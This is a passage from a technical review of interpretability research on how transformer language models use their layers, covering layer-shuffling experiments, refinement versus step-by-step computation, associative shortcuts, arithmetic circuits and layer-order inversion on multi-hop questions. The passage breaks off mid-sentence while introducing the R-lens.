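In similar experiments on language models, Lad, Lee and colleagues (*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, 2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting, which suggests that some neighbouring layers do nearly the same thing in either order. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial. Both findings mostly concern ordinary text, though, where predicting the next word rarely requires several steps of reasoning.

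Lad and colleagues propose that a forward pass has four stages:

1. Early layers combine tokens into words and names.
2. The next layers work out features such as which meaning of "bank" applies.
3. From about the midpoint, layers turn these features into candidate next words.
4. The last layers suppress unlikely candidates.

In their models, a probe for word meaning was most accurate near the middle, where the logit lens showed no confident prediction. Neurons that promote particular words became common only from about the midpoint. The refinement view therefore fits the upper half of the network well, but the lower half has hardly any guess to refine. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds guesses in early layers, but they are mostly words frequent in any text, and later layers replace many of them. It also finds that models settle function words such as "the" earlier than facts or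 the results of reasoning.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, working mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and the older BERT. They kept the first and last layers in place and altered a stretch of middle layers, from a single layer to nearly all of them. The table lists their changes from most to least damaging, judged by Llama's median score on five standard tests.

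| Change | What runs in place of the normal middle layers |
|---|---|
| Repeat | The centre layer, as many times as there were layers |
| Skip | Nothing |
| Parallel | All of them at once on the same input, with their results averaged |
| Reverse | All of them, from last to first |
| Random | All of them in random order |
| Looped parallel | As in parallel, with the average fed back in, three times in total |

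Except for repeating the centre layer, these changes lowered the scores gradually. The middle layers must therefore use a common format, since each could still contribute when its input came from a different layer than usual. They also do different work, because replacing them with copies of the centre layer lowered the scores more than removing them did, so any refinement they perform is not the same correction applied repeatedly.

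When layers run in parallel only once, none can use another's result. In the looped version, each further loop lets every layer use what all the others produced in the previous loop, so three loops allow chains of up to three dependent layers. Looping improved the scores considerably, and the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers run in parallel. This suggests that many layers need the results of others, even though the model tolerates changes in their exact order. That tolerance varies between models. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama, but Pythia 6.9B was less tolerant, especially of reordering.

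### Arithmetic and abstract reasoning suffer most

In most variants, including skipping layers, reversing them and running them in parallel, scores fell most steeply on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions that Sun, Pickett and colleagues class as abstract reasoning. Scores on common-sense tests fell less. When layers ran in parallel, GSM8K was the only test on which performance collapsed instead of declining gradually. The researchers take this as a sign that some reasoning within a single forward pass depends on the order of the layers.

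One of their examples asks for the cost of three pairs of shorts at $16.50, three pairs of trousers at $22.50 and three pairs of shoes at $42. With a few middle layers run in parallel, Llama still wrote down the correct multiplications, but it gave the results as 50.50, 70.50 and 142 instead of 49.50, 67.50 and 126. The plan for the solution, which the model can spread over many written tokens, was still correct. The results of the multiplications, which it has to carry out within a few forward passes, were wrong but roughly the right size. This is a single example, but it is what one would expect if arithmetic needs some layers to run after others.

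Defenders of refinement can reply that small errors lower scores more on some tests than on others. A GSM8K answer counts only if the final number is exactly right, so small losses of accuracy at each step multiply. If reordering cut the chance of getting each step right to 90%, a seven-step solution would succeed only 48% of the time, even if no step depended on layer order in any special way. This could explain much of the drop on GSM8K. It is a weaker explanation for ARC, which is multiple choice, like the common-sense tests where scores held up.

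Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) give a more developed reply in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They measured how far each layer turns the state vector in Pythia models of different depths. The first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle. The middle layers turned it by small, similar amounts, a pattern that held for 99.6% of tokens in the model they examined most closely. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the state less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If the extra layers had added new reasoning steps, the lower layers of deep and shallow models should have looked alike, with the new steps in the layers above them.

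They also examined how a model's error falls as it gets deeper. Using about 200 data points from an earlier study of model size, they separated the effect of depth $\ell$ from those of width and training data, and fitted it with a term proportional to $1/\ell^{\alpha}$. The best value of $\alpha$ was 1.2, give or take 0.3. They compared this with the predictions of two kinds of refinement:

- **Smooth refinement.** Each layer takes one short step along a smooth path to the answer. With more layers, the steps follow the path more closely. In a fully trained network, the error should typically fall as $1/\ell^3$.
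- **Averaging.** Each layer makes its own noisy estimate of the whole correction. The average of $\ell$ independent estimates is off by about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and the error depends on the square of this, so it should fall as $1/\ell$.

The fit favours averaging, and so does the finding that successive updates to the state were nearly at right angles, since steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions. The exponent alone isn't decisive, because small networks trained to copy a smooth process also had exponents near 1 until their training was complete.

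If most layers contribute to an average, that would explain why shuffling them does so little harm, since an average doesn't depend on order. Order does matter for some tasks, and to explain this, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that layers form groups, each with a different function, and that averaging happens within each group. They repeated the Space Needle experiment of Meng and colleagues in Pythia 12B and found two such groups, an earlier one that retrieves facts about the building and a later one that extracts "Seattle". This brings their account much closer to the step-by-step view, because a model with several groups could carry out several steps in order. The evidence for averaging also comes from all tokens taken together, so it doesn't show how often the groups carry out steps in order on hard problems.

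In several model families, neighbouring layers are also less independent than simple averaging implies. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 complete reversal. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion, so it was responding to that contribution. The effect was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and appeared about a fifth of the way through.

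Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. This is still refinement, but the order of the two layers matters, since a layer can't remove features that haven't been added yet. The reversals were most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation. This may partly explain why arithmetic suffers when layers run in parallel, though nobody has tested the connection. The effect was absent from GPT-2, one of the two families in which Lad and colleagues swapped layers, so swapping may not be as easy in newer models.

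### Why later layers change so little

The first-order argument works best when each layer's contribution is small compared with the state it joins. In most current language models, a design choice called pre-layer normalization makes this likely. Before each part of a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales what it reads to a standard size. It then adds the result to the original stream, which it has not rescaled:

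$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(\text{LN}(h_l))$$

Here $\text{LN}$ is the rescaling. The stream therefore tends to grow as layers add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate of how fast. If $L$ layers each add a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the squared length of the sum is $L$ on average, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. After four layers, the next vector of length 1 is half as long as the stream, and after 100 layers it is a tenth as long. To overwrite the stream, a layer would need an output about $\sqrt{L}$ long. Trained models compensate to some extent. Lad and colleagues found larger MLP outputs towards the end of all 16 models they examined.

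*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) found that deep layers contribute much less than expected in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and attributed this to pre-layer normalization. Designers adopted it because it makes deep transformers easier to train, but as *DepthBench* (2026) notes, a model that trains well may still make little use of its later layers. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with ordinary pre-layer normalization stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while a design that widens the residual stream kept improving over almost the whole range of depths tested.

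This complicates the case for refinement, because small, late corrections may be a side effect of normalization more than the best way to solve the problem. A different design might use its upper layers more for new steps. It is still uncertain how much of the effect comes from normalization. Sun, Song and colleagues proposed dividing the rescaled input to layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$ to restore the influence of deep layers. But in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), this scaling concentrated the computation in earlier layers and did not increase the use of later ones.

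Models trained on proteins show much the same pattern. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) examined 26 models from seven families that predict sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They skipped a layer at some positions in a sequence and measured how much the later layers changed at other positions. Skipping early layers usually had large effects, while skipping late ones had small effects, and this contrast grew with model size in most families. Readouts of the developing prediction also showed late layers mainly adjusting it. The study adapted its method from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), which had found a similar drop in effects halfway through language models.

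Some of these protein models fill in gaps instead of predicting the next item, so the pattern does not depend on human language or next-word prediction. But they are all transformers, so the architecture may still be the cause. The pattern also had exceptions. In ESM3, the layers with the least effect were mostly the earliest, and in ProGen3, which uses only part of its network for each token, the contrast did not grow with model size. Part of the decline also results from the measurement itself, because a late layer can affect other positions only through attention in the layers above it, and few of those remain.

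### Putting 48 shuffled blocks back in order

A network can tolerate a lot of shuffling and still have one exact order that a researcher can recover. The trading firm Jane Street made a puzzle by taking apart a small residual network with 48 blocks and mixing up the pieces. It also gave solvers 10,000 rows of data with the original network's predictions. In *I Dropped a Neural Net*, Park (2026) reassembled the blocks and then recovered their order from about $10^{61}$ possibilities.

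Park first sorted the blocks by how much each one added to the raw input, smallest first, because later blocks in trained networks tend to add more. The resulting order had a mean squared error of 0.037 against the original predictions. Park then went through the sequence repeatedly and swapped neighbouring blocks whenever that reduced the error. After 122 swaps, the error was zero and the order was correct. Sorting by the size of each block's output weights, which requires no data, gave a worse starting point but needed only 72 swaps.

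The method works because the blocks nearly commute. If blocks A and B add $r_A$ and $r_B$ to the state, swapping their order changes the result by roughly $\lVert r_A\rVert\,\lVert r_B\rVert$. Swapping two blocks that each change the state by about 10% would therefore change the result by about 1%. That is small enough for a shuffled network to keep working fairly well, but large enough to detect if the original predictions are available for comparison.

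A recoverable order need not be an order of reasoning steps. During training, each block adapted to the state produced by the blocks before it, so it works best in its original place. This would be true even if every block only corrected small errors left by earlier ones. Park's method uses the size of the blocks' contributions and the accuracy of the final output, neither of which shows what a block computes. The network also predicts a single number from 48 unlabelled measurements, and Park could not work out what they represent, so there is no dependency graph to compare the recovered order with. Evidence of reasoning steps would require finding an intermediate variable that one block writes and a later block uses, as Wang and colleagues did in their three-layer transformer.

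## The view that networks reason by a different route

Wang and colleagues found that a transformer with fewer layers than a chain has links can work on several links at once. Such a network does more than refine a guess, because it produces intermediate results that its later layers need. But a person who followed the chain from its start would never write those results down. On the different-route view, this is expected, because networks compute in steps that suit a machine that has few layers and processes every token position at the same time.

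### Joining links instead of following them

Suppose the input lists the links of a chain, a→b→c→d→e, and the task is to find the item four links after a. The obvious method is to look up a and find b, then look up b and find c, and so on. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so a network that did this with one lookup per layer would need four layers.

The alternative is to join neighbouring links first. The network can combine a→b and b→c into a link from a to c, and c→d and d→e into a link from c to e. Neither join depends on the other's result, so both can happen in the same layer. The next layer then joins a→c and c→e to get a→e.

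| After | Following the chain | Joining neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | b | a→c and c→e |
| 2 layers | c | a→e |
| 3 layers | d | |
| 4 layers | e | |

Joining works because following links is associative, which means that the steps can be grouped in any way that keeps their sequence. If $f_1$ to $f_4$ are the four lookups, then

$$f_4(f_3(f_2(f_1(a)))) = \big((f_4 \circ f_3)\circ(f_2 \circ f_1)\big)(a)$$

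where $f_2 \circ f_1$ is the single function that does $f_1$ and then $f_2$. Each round of joining doubles the length of the combined links, so a chain of 1,000 links takes only ten rounds.

The order of the layers then matches no reading of the chain from start to end. The last link, d→e, comes into use in the same layer as the first. A probe could find e in that layer, as the end of c→e, although nothing yet connects it to a. The network never represents b or d as the place reached from a. It also forms c→e without using the starting point, and would have formed it if the question had started somewhere else. Yet the steps are real. If a researcher replaced c→e with c→x after the first layer, the answer should change to x. The network respects a dependency graph, but the graph is a branching tree instead of a line. (A model could in principle treat relations between facts this way too, by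 combining "mother" and "spouse" before it has identified whose mother is meant.)

### How many steps fit into a given number of layers

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, worked out how far joining can take a transformer in one forward pass. They assume that the hidden states are wide enough to hold many tokens at once, and that the first layer only binds the two tokens of each pair together, as in Wang and colleagues' model. In every later layer, a position collects everything held by any earlier position that shares a token with it. With $L$ layers, the largest number of steps $S$ that the model can carry out then satisfies

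$$2^{L-1}-1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

For three layers, this gives three or four steps, and for ten layers, between 511 and 9,841.

A three-layer model shows where both bounds come from. The last position starts with only the token a. Layer 1 binds the pairs. In layer 2, the last position finds the pair a→b and copies b, while the pairs b→c and c→d join. In layer 3, the last position uses b to find the joined pairs and copies d. It therefore advances one step in layer 2 and two in layer 3. This works whatever order the pairs appear in, because whichever of b→c and c→d comes later in the text can copy from the other.

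For the last position to make a fourth step, b, c, d and e must all be in one place by layer 3. Only the middle pair, c→d, can gather them in a single layer, by collecting b→c and d→e at the same time. The causal mask allows this only if c→d comes after both of the other pairs in the text. The upper bound describes inputs whose pairs come in such favourable orders throughout.

Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training three-layer transformers and giving them pairs that had not occurred in training. The widest models solved three-step problems almost perfectly. On four-step problems, the researchers report a test accuracy of 46.1% in one place and about 35% to 40% in another. Accuracy was about 90% when the third link came after the second and fourth, and about 20% otherwise. The order in which the text lists the links would not matter to someone following the chain from a, so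 this pattern is good evidence of joining. In one example, the researchers also cut attention connections one at a time to see which ones the answer depended on. With a favourable order, the answer depended on the connections the theory predicts, but with an unfavourable order, the connections it depended on formed no clear pattern.

On five-step problems, which the model should not be able to solve, accuracy fell to 25.1%. That is still well above the 8.4% that a two-layer model scored on two-step problems, which Tian and colleagues regard as close to guessing. The larger model may therefore have narrowed down the candidates in some way that the theory doesn't account for.

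Joining links also requires wider hidden states. On three-step problems, the three-layer model scored 11.9% with states of 128 numbers and 99.6% with 512. A four-layer model, which has enough layers to follow one link at a time, scored close to 100% with only 128. The route a network takes may depend on whether it is short of layers or width.

### Shortcuts through an automaton

Chains of links are one case of a more general problem, keeping track of something that changes. An automaton is an idealised machine with a fixed set of states. It reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol moves it from its current state to the next:

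$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after symbol $\sigma_t$, and $\delta$ is the rule for changing state. A light switch is an automaton with two states and the symbols "press" and "leave alone". An automaton, by definition, needs 100 steps to read 100 symbols.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can always track the state of a finite-state machine in far fewer layers than there are input symbols. Their construction treats each symbol as a function from every possible state to the next one. For a light switch, "press" turns on into off and off into on, so two presses combined leave the light as it was, whichever state it started in. By combining functions in this way, a transformer can process $T$ symbols with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$. Its intermediate results describe what a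 stretch of symbols would do to any state, so most of them are not states of the machine.

Some automata allow even shorter routes. To find whether the light is on, a transformer can use one layer of attention to count all the presses at once, and its MLP can then work out whether the count is odd. For a large class of automata, called solvable, the number of layers need not grow with input length, though the network may have to be extremely wide. An automaton that tracks every possible rearrangement of five objects is not solvable. For such automata, no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length, unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different, are the same.

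These proofs show what a transformer could do. To see what transformers learn in practice, Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, with inputs of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy for every automaton with a finite number of states. A network with 16 layers can't take 100 steps at one per layer, so these models must have used some shortcut.

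Their failures suggest that these networks count the 1s and then determine whether the total is odd. A model trained to report whether the number of 1s was odd did worse when the test inputs contained an unusual number of 1s. A network that flipped its state at each 1 should not have this problem, because it never computes the total. A network that counts first must learn whether each total is odd or even, and the training data included few examples of the unusual totals. Accuracy also fell sharply on inputs longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates a state one symbol at a time, remained perfectly accurate on both tests. So did a transformer trained to write out each state before computing the next, with its attention biased towards recent tokens.

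### Tracking rearranged objects

Liu, Ash and colleagues looked at only a few attention patterns inside their models, and do not claim that these follow the constructions in the proofs. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal states more closely. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. Before examining the states, they worked out what probing would show under each of four possible algorithms.

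| Algorithm | What it does | Where a probe should find the right order of the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one rearrangement per layer | At one more position with each layer |
| Parallel | Finishes in a fixed number of layers | At every position from the same layer |
| Associative | Joins neighbouring stretches | At about twice as many positions with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Finds the parity first, the rest by joining | As for associative, but with parity readable early everywhere |

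Any rearrangement of objects can be made by swapping two at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The parities of successive rearrangements add up, so a network can compute the parity of the final order quickly, which rules out half of the possible answers.

Every model that Li and colleagues analysed in detail matched one of the last two rows. They found no evidence of sequential or fully parallel computation, although a transformer could in theory carry out either on some of these inputs. Patching experiments supported the probe results. The researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original hidden states for the first few positions at a given layer. Restoring a short stretch brought back the original answer in low layers but had no effect in higher layers, because the information had already moved to later positions. The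 stretch that could be restored without effect grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from joining.

Models of the parity type had attention heads in early layers that picked out the odd rearrangements. Such a network can represent the parity of the final order long before it represents where any object is. When the same model was trained on the same data in a different order, it sometimes learned the other algorithm. So neither the problem nor the architecture determines the order of the steps by itself.

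Li and colleagues caution that any network using one of these algorithms should show the matching pattern, but a network could show the pattern and still work differently in detail. They also trained these models specifically for the task, so it remains open whether language models use the same method to follow events in a story.

### Adding 36 and 59

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 from right to left: 6 plus 9 is 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9. They can't settle the tens digit until they know the carry. Lindsey and colleagues used the same method of tracing features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the general-purpose model that completed the sentence about Dallas, and found that it splits the problem differently, into two paths. One path works with rough sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to produce "near 92". The other works only with last digits.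 It has a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and this feature promotes answers ending in 5. The two paths combine at the end to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The two paths run independently until they meet, and nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying the 1. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carry. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but learned to add separately, through whatever adjustments to its weights gave right answers.

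The last-digit feature that helps with sums such as 36 + 59 was also active on a list of academic references, where the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model can therefore use the same feature on inputs that don't look like sums, which memorised answers to sums could not explain.

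Claude can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also combine with features that signal a further multiplication and feed into later features that lead to 27. The model follows the order that the brackets require, though it may do the addition in its own way. The different-route and step-by-step views can therefore both be right about the same answer, at different levels of detail.

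### From August to February through 14

Calendar questions provide a stronger test, because researchers had a reasonable guess about the route and it was wrong. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. Some people do this too, but 14 doesn't appear in the question. The reasonable guess was that the model would move halfway round a circle, since language models represent the months, like the days of the week, as points arranged in a circle.

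The researchers first located where the model does the addition. They trained a search procedure to find a small part of the hidden state that carries a given variable, such as the starting month. They counted it as found if swapping that part between two questions changed the answer accordingly. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting month and swapping the number of months to add each worked more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the result began to work nearly every time. The circular arrangement of the answer could not be reliably found at that position until layers 22 to 25, so the model had combined its inputs before it placed the result on the circle.

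To find out what the result was, Feucht and colleagues copied it between different kinds of question. After they copied the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. The equivalent test worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. Copying in the opposite direction, from the question about August into an unrelated sum, made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Such tests matched the prediction in over 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both lead to March.

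The method also showed where some errors arise. Llama often fails when the sum is large, as when it is asked which month comes twenty months after October. But when the state from a months question it got wrong was copied into a sum, the model still produced the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of trials. In those cases, it had computed the total correctly but failed at the second step.

Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Deleting them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each tracking where the sum falls in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The cycle of 10, for example, gives the last digit. None of the cycles has the length of a week or a year. The outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a direction that represents the sum's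 place in the group's cycle, and its places in all the cycles together identify the sum.

This computation has two ordered steps, with an intermediate variable that researchers can read, move and replace. But it has been established only for one model and for questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February.

### A different algorithm or none

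Another study of Llama models, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It examined how Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and concluded that they use neither an algorithm nor memorised answers. Attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. In Llama 3 8B, the MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer there. For each of the four basic operations, 200 neurons per layer were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

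Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. No single rule gives the answer, but 158 satisfies more of the active rules than other candidate answers do. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Deleting all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts.

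If the network does arithmetic only with rules that each read the inputs and add to the scores of answers, the order of the layers matters little. The rules could run in any order, much like the averaged estimates of the refinement view. But some of the neurons work differently. They respond to only one of the two numbers and often write information for later layers instead of raising the scores of answers.

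An algorithm, even an unfamiliar one, has intermediate results that later steps need. The best way to distinguish it from a loose collection of rules is to name one of these results in advance, then move it into a context where it should have a specific effect. Llama's intermediate sum of 14 passes this test, because there would be no reason for a state from "6+8=" to produce February if the two tasks did not share a numerical sum. Naming the result in advance matters because a researcher who chooses the algorithm after seeing the data can usually find one that fits. Even when adding three numbers, a network could start with any of several partial sums.

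Errors are also informative, because an algorithm's errors should follow from its steps. The three-layer model of Tian and colleagues failed mostly when the third link came too early in the text, as their theory predicted. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a comparable explanation of wrong answers in Llama 3 8B. On average, more rules applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, although they had suspected that too few applied. The rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. A sum of many weak contributions would fail in this way, and the result doesn't identify a particular step that went wrong.

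A failure on longer or unusual inputs is less useful as evidence that a network has no algorithm. Counting the 1s and then checking whether the total is odd is an algorithm, and networks that appear to use it fail on unfamiliar totals. Gradual damage from deleting neurons is also inconclusive. When Feucht and colleagues deleted only the two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, Llama's predictions shifted towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity rather than breaking down.

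The two accounts of Llama may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active for even results is one rule among many in the first account and part of the cycle of 2 in the second. Neurons that look like a bag of rules when examined one at a time can form an organised calculation as a group. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such cycles for addition, but regard them as only part of the mechanism. They studied four operations and results up to 1,000, while Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, mostly in one layer. The evidence for a definite algorithm is therefore good for small sums but much weaker for multiplication and division.

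Both studies also used models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. The school method needs separate digits, which these models would first have to extract. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model reading numbers one digit at a time might calculate differently.

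## Do intermediate results appear in the order the problem requires?

On the step-by-step view, the bridge entities of a chained question should become decodable in order, with the answer last. Intermediate results in Claude's J-space appeared in the expected order for a long sum, and most research on two-hop questions has found the same for facts. Liu and colleagues, who coined the term "layer-order inversion", tested the prediction on longer chains.

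### Questions with up to four hops

The questions come from MQuAKE, a benchmark that lists the intermediate facts behind each question and words the question in several ways. A four-hop question might be "What is the capital of the country where the founder of the company that makes the iPhone was born?" The chain runs from the iPhone through Apple, Steve Jobs and the United States to Washington. The main analysis includes only cases where the model correctly answered the full question and every single-hop question. Llama 3 8B had 1,214 such cases, including 275 with four hops. The older GPT-J-6B had 408, including only 42 with four hops.

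Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to read the hidden states at two positions, the last token of the subject (here "iPhone") and the last token of the question. For each entity in the chain, they recorded the earliest layer at which it appeared in the readout. The table gives the average layers.

| Model and number of hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last token | First bridge entity, at the last token |
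|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two | 4.61 | 10.11 | 11.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, three | 4.08 | 4.64 | 17.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, four | 5.61 | 4.24 | 19.43 |
| GPT-J-6B, two | 4.35 | 8.38 | 7.81 |
| GPT-J-6B, three | 3.60 | 5.05 | 9.91 |
| GPT-J-6B, four | 5.37 | 9.47 | 13.00 |

The key comparison is between the first bridge entity at the subject token and the answer at the last token. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer was decodable at layer 4.24 on average, and the first bridge entity only at layer 5.61. At any layer, the last token can use information from the subject token only from lower layers. So if the subject token really contains nothing about Apple until layer 5 or 6, an answer present at layer 4 of the last token can't depend on that information. The bridge entity becomes decodable much later at the last token, but this is weaker evidence because the model may already have used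 that entity at an earlier position.

The averages show no inversion on two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues think this is why earlier studies, which mostly used such questions, concluded that models perform the hops in order. But GPT-J's averages stay in the expected order even with four hops, at 5.37 for the first bridge entity and 9.47 for the answer, so only one model in this comparison shows the inversion.

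The change is more gradual when Llama 3 questions are counted individually. When Patchscopes could decode both the answer and the first bridge entity, the answer appeared first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. Inversion is therefore fairly common even on two-hop questions, although it doesn't show in their average. Both entities could be decoded in only 116 of the 275 four-hop questions, and Liu and colleagues do not specify which token positions they used for this count.

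### Broad recall followed by extraction

To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues propose that MLPs in shallow layers recall many facts related to the text so far, including possible answers, and attention in deeper layers then extracts the relevant ones. They call recall vertical when it builds up across layers at one token, and horizontal when it builds up across tokens as the context grows. In the iPhone question, the words "capital" and "iPhone" together might bring up Washington before the model has worked out who founded Apple. They compare this early recall at the last token to intuition. Because of the causal mask, recall at the last token can't help with lookups at earlier tokens, but it can influence the final choice of answer.

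The paper writes the probability of the answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a sum over possible routes $\pi$:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

One route takes the hops in order, and another recalls the answer directly. Under this proposal, the hop-aligned hypothesis describes the most likely route on short questions, not a fixed procedure. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used both a path through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Liu and colleagues did not measure how likely each route was, so the formula expresses the proposal but doesn't test it.

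They did test whether the early recall matters. They added noise to the subject in one run, then copied single states from that run into a normal run. The two runs differ only in the subject, so if copying a state lowers the probability of the correct answer, information about the subject had already reached that position and layer, and the answer depended on it.

In GPT-J, damaging shallow states at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than damaging states at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, damage at the last tokens had much less effect than damage at the subject. Damaging the output of deep attention layers at the last token also had clear effects, which were larger for longer chains, as the extraction part of the proposal predicts.

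The early answers and the evidence that shallow states matter thus come mainly from different models. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's answer appears before the first bridge entity, but its shallow states at the end of the question have little influence. Shallow states have more influence in GPT-J, where the answer doesn't come first on average. Liu and colleagues take this contrast to mean that weaker models depend more on intuition, which is plausible but hard to check with two models. Even in GPT-J, damaging the shallow states may have removed the subject's name or a partial result instead of an early answer.

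The proposal also covers errors. When a model could recall every fact in a chain but still got the question wrong, later entities were less often decodable in shallow layers, and the answer often failed to overtake the bridge entities in deep ones. The step-by-step view predicts much the same, because a failed lookup leaves no result to decode. Liu and colleagues also reinterpret back-patching, a repair that moves a state from a later layer into an earlier one. They argue that it strengthens recall in the shallow layers, whereas Biran and colleagues thought it let the second hop use layers it had missed. The success of back-patching therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

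### How an answer can seem to come early

An early answer is evidence against step-by-step reasoning only if the model uses it instead of working through the hops. A model could guess Washington because the question asks for a capital and Washington is a famous one, then work through the hops and reach the same answer. Biran and colleagues tried to filter out questions whose answers can be guessed this way. Liu and colleagues instead required correct answers to the single-hop questions, which doesn't remove easily guessed ones.

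This matters more for longer chains. GPT-J qualified on only 42 of the 680 four-hop questions in the analysis. If the long questions that a model gets right tend to be the guessable ones, inversion will increase with the number of hops even if the model reasons in the same way throughout. Much of this fits Liu and colleagues' own explanation, which includes association. But the inversion would then be a sign that the model makes an extra guess alongside the hops, and the model might still depend on the hops for its answer.

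A Patchscopes readout can also contain an entity's name by chance. Liu and colleagues adopted a procedure from Biran and colleagues that inserts each hidden state into every layer of the readout run, generates three texts each time, and counts a success if any text names the entity. In a 32-layer model, each state gets nearly 100 chances, so the earliest successful layer is likely to be too low. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that readouts from shallow layers contain random text, often with the names of countries or cities.

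They therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of readouts least similar to the question. Applying this filter across the whole dataset shrank the gap between the answer and the first bridge entity on Llama 3's four-hop questions from 1.37 layers to 0.17. Applying it to each question separately shrank the gap to 0.78 layers. The order stayed the same under both filters, but some of the early readouts were probably noise. At the subject token, the average layer for the answer rose from 4.64 to 10.26 with the first filter and to 6.98 with the second. Neither filter would remove a guess prompted by the question's wording, because such a guess resembles the question.

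The layers of the readout run can also compute an answer that the original run had not yet reached. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes to correct failed two-step reasoning, raising accuracy on their test from about 20% with ordinary generation to 50%. Their prompts for that task differed from the one Liu and colleagues used, but the result shows that a readout can supply a missing step. Filtering by similarity doesn't address this problem, and neither does noise patching, which measures the effect of a state without identifying its contents.

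Liu and colleagues read only two positions, so they could have missed a bridge entity stored at another token, such as one earlier in a long name. This would make bridge entities seem to arrive later than they do.

### Earlier readings with the R-lens

The R-lens, released in August 2026, shows how late a tool can be in detecting an intermediate result. It is a modification of the J-lens, whose readings from low layers are often meaningless, probably because errors build up as the calculation works backwards from the final layer. The R-lens simplifies this backward calculation in three ways:

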